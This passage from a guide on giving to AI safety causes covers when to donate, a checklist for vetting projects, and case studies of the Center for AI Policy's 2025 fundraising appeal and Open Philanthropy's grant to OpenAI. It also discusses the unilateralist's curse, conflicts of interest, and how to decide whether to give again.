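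The table applies the timing rule to both kinds of donor, assuming a 90% chance that the money is still useful and still given. The ordinary donor earns 5% a year for three years while funding for AI safety triples. The other donor's money grows tenfold while funding grows twentyfold. The last column assumes that new donors would soon pay for any work that today's donors leave undone, so a dollar is worth as much later as now.

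| Donor | If today's work can't wait | If later money can do the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary investments | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| AI investments that grow tenfold | 0.45 | 9 |

An ordinary donor does nearly three times as much good by giving now if the work is urgent, and gains almost nothing by waiting if it isn't, so she can decide to give now without knowing who is right about the intelligence explosion. The decision is much harder for a donor who can realistically expect to multiply her money by ten, because waiting could halve the good she does or increase it ninefold.

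Large donors' decisions should also affect when small donors give. If large donors follow MacAskill's advice and keep 95% of their money until 2030, the field will have less money over the next three years and far more afterwards, which makes a small gift more valuable now and less valuable later.

Most small donors give from a salary, so they have already put off most of their giving without meaning to. Someone who plans to give $6,000 a year for 30 years will give $180,000 in total. Under Dickens's model, she would give $36,000 of that in the first year, which she probably can't afford, so the model provides no reason to hold back this year's $6,000. If she has savings she is sure she won't need, the model would even favor giving more than usual.

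A short wait can make sense if it helps a donor choose better. The Transformative AI Fund's first report and Giving What We Can's evaluation of the fund should both come out within a few months, and most of Anthropic's employees may not be able to give their shares until May. If funding tripled at a steady pace over the year, waiting three months would reduce a gift's value by about a quarter. The wait would be worthwhile if the new information led the donor to a project at least a third better, but not if she already knew where she wanted to give.

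## How to check a project before giving

A donor may have chosen a project only because a friend or a well-written appeal persuaded her. Before giving, she can ask the six questions in this table. People who give through a fund leave these questions to its managers.

| Question | A good answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How would the work reduce a risk? | "We test whether AI models can help design viruses, and two companies have agreed to use the test" | "We raise awareness", with nobody named who would act differently |
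| What have these people produced? | Work that outsiders use and that the donor can find herself | Long counts of meetings and posts |
| How much money is missing, and what would the next dollars buy? | "We have $60,000 of the $100,000 we need, and the next $15,000 pays for a three-month trial" | No budget, or the same emergency every year |
| Who declined to fund it, and why? | Names, reasons and permission to call them | "Funders don't understand us" |
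| How could it do harm? | A realistic danger, and a person who can stop the work | "It can't" |
| What result would justify giving again? | Something that might not happen, with a date | "Continued progress" |

A few minutes on the first and third questions is enough for a $100 gift, but a $10,000 gift justifies working through all six and making a phone call or two.

### An appeal with a month to go

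In May 2025 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, asked the public for money in *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* and warned that CAIP would otherwise have to close within 30 days. His appeal is a good one for practising how to check a project because he disclosed a lot of unflattering information and readers argued in the comments about whether to give.

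CAIP had a specific answer to the first question. It wanted Congress to require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and to set up a small office that could block a system's release if the audit was inadequate. Green-Lowe didn't expect this to pass soon. He thought Congress would most likely act after an AI disaster small enough for normal government to survive, and he wanted staffers to know CAIP and have its bill ready by then.

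Putting a number on each step helps, even if the number is made up. Suppose there is a 30% chance of such a disaster, a 20% chance that Congress then passes a strong law, and a 5% chance that CAIP makes the difference.

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.3%

That could still be worth $1.6 million a year, CAIP's minimum budget. But a donor who writes out the steps can see that she knows almost nothing about the last one and should spend her research time on it.

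Green-Lowe reported that CAIP, with a staff of at most ten, held 406 meetings with congressional offices, ran 20 events and published 122 blog posts in under two years. These numbers show effort, but the better evidence was that three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills and the sponsors of three bills had quoted CAIP in press releases. A donor could look up the press releases but couldn't check the edits, because Green-Lowe said that naming the offices would break Washington's rules of discretion, and none of the edited bills passed.

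She could also have looked up the people. CAIP's launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, named a different chief executive, and the 2025 appeal mentioned that much of the original team had left. A former staff member later wrote in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* that CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and that disagreements about its direction contributed to two founding members leaving early. She might have learned this in time by calling someone who had left.

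### What $10,000 would have bought

Green-Lowe said that nearly all of CAIP's budget went on staff, and he saw no sensible way to shrink because it had only two lobbyists for all 535 members of Congress. A gift of $10,000 therefore paid for a little over two days of CAIP's work. Those two days were of little use unless a lot more money followed, and Green-Lowe admitted that even generous gifts from all five of his remaining prospects would barely cover the rest of the year.

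One reader wasn't willing to give alone but would have joined a pact that took effect once enough others had pledged. Green-Lowe pointed him to a campaign on Manifund, for a CAIP project on chemical and biological risks from AI, which would return the money if it raised less than $50,000. But $50,000 was 11 days of CAIP's spending. A minimum protects donors from paying for a doomed organisation only if it is high enough to keep the organisation alive. (Green-Lowe did offer to run a campaign with a higher minimum if several other people wanted one.)

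### Who had said no

In 2024, several donors wrote CAIP six-figure cheques after half an hour on Zoom. In 2025, Green-Lowe wrote, he had tried eight funders without success, including Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. None could share a specific criticism. They told him they had better options, that politics no longer looked like an effective route, or that third parties had advised them against CAIP.

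Even this list needed checking. Someone from Manifund replied in the comments that they hadn't spoken with CAIP before. CAIP may have approached one of Manifund's regrantors, but a donor who assumed Manifund had evaluated CAIP before refusing it could have been wrong.

Another commenter warned about adverse selection. If well-informed funders choose first, the projects still asking the public for money will be worse on average than they look. Funders also have good reasons to keep their criticisms private, so their silence isn't reassuring. The commenter would give in such a case only for one of a few reasons:

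- the project can't do much harm, which he doubted for political work;
- the donor knows why the funders refused and disagrees with them;
- she thinks little of their judgment in general;
- she knows as much about the project as they do.

He also doubted that funders had refused simply because political grants are awkward for them. If that were the only reason, he would have expected them to recommend CAIP to someone freer to make such grants.

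A more sympathetic donor set out his reasoning publicly. He believed that American regulation and international treaties were the best ways to make AI safe, and that someone had to write the laws. He knew of only two groups that had done so, CAIP and one other. He guessed that large funders were too timid about politics, but worried that they might know something he didn't, that CAIP might close anyway, and that an organisation unable to shrink would always struggle for money. After thinking about it overnight, he gave $10,000, and someone else gave $30,000.

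His reasoning was careful, except that he thought he could in some sense claim all the credit for CAIP's later work if his gift gave it just enough time to recover. CAIP's other donors could claim the same, as could each of 40 donors who together reach a Manifund minimum.

A donor might learn something useful by asking a grantmaker a question they can answer without breaking a confidence, such as "Would you be sorry to see someone else fund this?" A quick "not at all" would be a good sign. A long pause could mean the grantmaker has doubts about the project, which would be valuable to know before giving.

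### How a grant can backfire

When research fails, the donor usually loses only her money. Some grants leave the world more dangerous than it was.

Safety research can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. A method that gets an AI system to follow instructions reliably also makes the system easier to sell, and the company may use the profits to build a more powerful one sooner. A donor can ask whether AI companies would pay for the work themselves. If they would, the work probably helps their products, and the companies don't need her money.

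In biology, the danger often comes from publishing results. Research on how a virus could escape a vaccine helps vaccine makers, but it also helps anyone who wants to build a weapon. In the early 2000s, two published studies worried some scientists so much that a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused. American microbiologists had gone further in 1974, when they stopped their work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference the next year had agreed on safety rules. A good project names someone outside the team who can block publication, and consults that person before the experiments start. A promise to publish everything is a warning sign in this field, although it is normally a virtue in science.

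Advocacy can make an issue partisan or produce a bad law. Green-Lowe wanted to work with Congress partly because it very rarely repeals laws, but a badly designed AI law would be just as hard to remove. The former staff member acknowledged this risk and suggested writing an expiry date into the bill. CAIP tried to build relationships with both parties. While preparing the post-mortem, the former staff member heard nobody argue that CAIP had done more harm than good, although people may not say that to someone who used to work there.

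### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

The most disputed grant in the field is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, over three years starting in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explained that the main benefit would come from this partnership, through which Karnofsky could encourage safety research and planning for future policy problems. Open Philanthropy expected the money itself to do some good too.

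People who defend the grant argue that it bought influence cheaply and changed little else. One defender, who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, wrote in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* that OpenAI was virtually certain to have started without the grant, though it would probably have had to raise money sooner.

A critic replied that money pays for experiments, and nobody knows beforehand which will succeed. He compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. If OpenAI had no other money, the grant would have given it a good chance of a breakthrough.

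1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

If OpenAI already had $100 million to spend, the grant would have raised its chance of success from 63% to 73%. If it could draw on the full $1 billion its first backers had talked about, the grant would have added only about 1 chance in 90,000. OpenAI spent roughly $32 million in 2017, so $10 million a year was a lot compared with its actual spending. The defender thought the urn was a bad comparison because investors also pay for smaller signs of progress.

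Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, raised a different worry within weeks of the announcement. He argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, namely Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Such an endorsement could encourage talented people who worry about AI to help build it.

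Karnofsky left OpenAI's board because his wife had helped start Anthropic, a competitor. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. If he had not returned, many of the grant's critics would now be calling it brilliant. The partnership was the main reason for the grant, but outsiders can see little that it achieved. A small donor has even less reason to try something similar. A $1,000 gift wouldn't get her a board seat, so it would have only the effects that Open Philanthropy's critics complain about.

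### When the most optimistic donor decides

Suppose four donors separately consider a biology project that would do slightly more harm than good. On a scale where zero means no effect, its true value is −1. The donors estimate it at −3, −1.5, −0.5 and +1. The average estimate is correct and three donors refuse, but the fourth pays for the project, so it goes ahead.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. It can happen even when no one is selfish or biased, and it gets worse as more people judge the project, as with the 20 donors who each had a 10% chance of being wrong. In the paper's model, where estimates are typically off by about 1, a project worth −1 has an even chance of going ahead when four people judge it.

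One historical example is Thomas Austin, who brought a couple of dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't.

A donor can check a project by treating other donors' refusals to fund it as evidence against it. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each donor can tell which it is 75% of the time. A donor who judges it good should put the odds at 3 to 1 that it is. But if four others have independently judged it harmful, each of their judgments divides those odds by three, which makes the odds 27 to 1 that the project is harmful.

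3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27

She should now think there is only a 1 in 28 chance that the project is good, even though she likes it. But if all four were repeating what one person had told them, they count as one opinion, and the odds are even. This mattered for CAIP because some of its funders had relied on third parties, so eight refusals could have been eight separate judgments or one repeated rumour. A funder that refuses because it has found something better also isn't saying that the project is harmful.

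Often a donor doesn't know whether anyone else has considered the project. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that her decision matters only if nobody else would fund it, so she should ask what she would believe in that case. But if everyone reasons this way and holds back, nobody funds the good projects either, and she can no longer learn anything from their holding back. The mathematical solution, which I can't imagine anyone following, is for donors to fund projects they like only some of the time. With 15 donors who are each right 75% of the time, and equal stakes either way, each should fund a project she likes about 15% of the time.

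Voting is simpler and works better. A harmful project has a 76% chance of finding a funder if five such donors decide separately, but only a 10% chance if they agree to follow the majority. A donor who can't organise a vote can imagine how the others would vote, and keep her money if she thinks most would oppose the project.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have mostly improved the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support them, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues would presumably have voted against it. They suspect that we remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. For a donor, the objection is decisive when the worst outcome is a paper nobody reads, so she can back a project that everyone else has rejected. But she should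 defer to others when a mistake could do people irreversible harm.

### Friends who fund each other

Independent opinions are hard to find in this field because so many people in it know each other. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* acknowledged in 2025 that many of its staff had close personal ties to organisations that benefited from its grants. Staff who investigated grants had to list relatives, partners, close friends and former employers who might be involved, and update the list at least once a year. Depending on how serious a conflict was, the investigator might have to tell the people approving the grant, let someone independent review it, or withdraw. These rules were sensible, but they didn't require staff to disclose conflicts to the public.

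In the OpenAI case, Open Philanthropy did disclose its connections to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising Open Philanthropy and living in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy was right to publish this, but readers still couldn't know whether someone with no friends at OpenAI would have made the grant. OpenAI's staff had also reviewed the explanation before it went online.

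Financial ties raise similar suspicions. One commenter on the CAIP post-mortem wondered whether funders gave so little to lobbying because some of the movement's leading figures gain when AI companies do well. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. The commenter didn't accuse either man of greed, and thought the bias could affect entirely sincere people. The former staff member's simpler explanation was that some funders trust the companies to behave responsibly and think it is too early to lobby against them. Both explanations could be true, and a donor can't tell them apart from outside.

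A donor also can't insist on advisers with no connections, since they would know very little. She can ask each adviser who pays them, whom they have worked or lived with, and whether they would gain from the gift. One of CAIP's supporters volunteered in the comments that he had worked with the group but that its funding didn't affect his income. An adviser deserves much less trust if the donor has to discover the connection herself. Praise is most valuable when it comes from a competitor who wanted the same grant.

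### Deciding whether to give again

A donor should choose her test before she gives, because afterwards she will want to believe the gift was good. Before its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and whether the two still agreed about the risks. Anyone can see that OpenAI is still a leading laboratory, but the important question was the one about influence. Even the grant's defender said that a board member's influence is hard to establish and that legal reasons might prevent people from discussing it. Small donors should pick tests they can check from outside.

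Green-Lowe asked people not to judge CAIP by whether Congress passed its bill in any particular year. That was fair, but a donor who agreed needed another test. The donor could have decided to give again only if, by the end of 2025, either a member of Congress had introduced a bill with mandatory audits or one of the funders that had refused to support CAIP had changed its mind.

CAIP ran out of money for most of its work in June and laid off most of its staff, which Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. A small reserve let it keep reviewing bills in confidence and supporting a network of volunteers. Restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or about $900,000 at minimum. When a former staff member tried to work out what CAIP had achieved, the simplest answer was that nobody really knew.

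The two gifts of $10,000 and $30,000 covered about nine days of CAIP's spending. The donor who slept on his decision had listed closure as a risk, so the fact that CAIP closed doesn't prove that he chose badly. He had also written that he would feel better if he had to pay only once CAIP had enough pledges to survive. If that minimum had been $800,000, about six months of CAIP's spending, he would have kept his $10,000.
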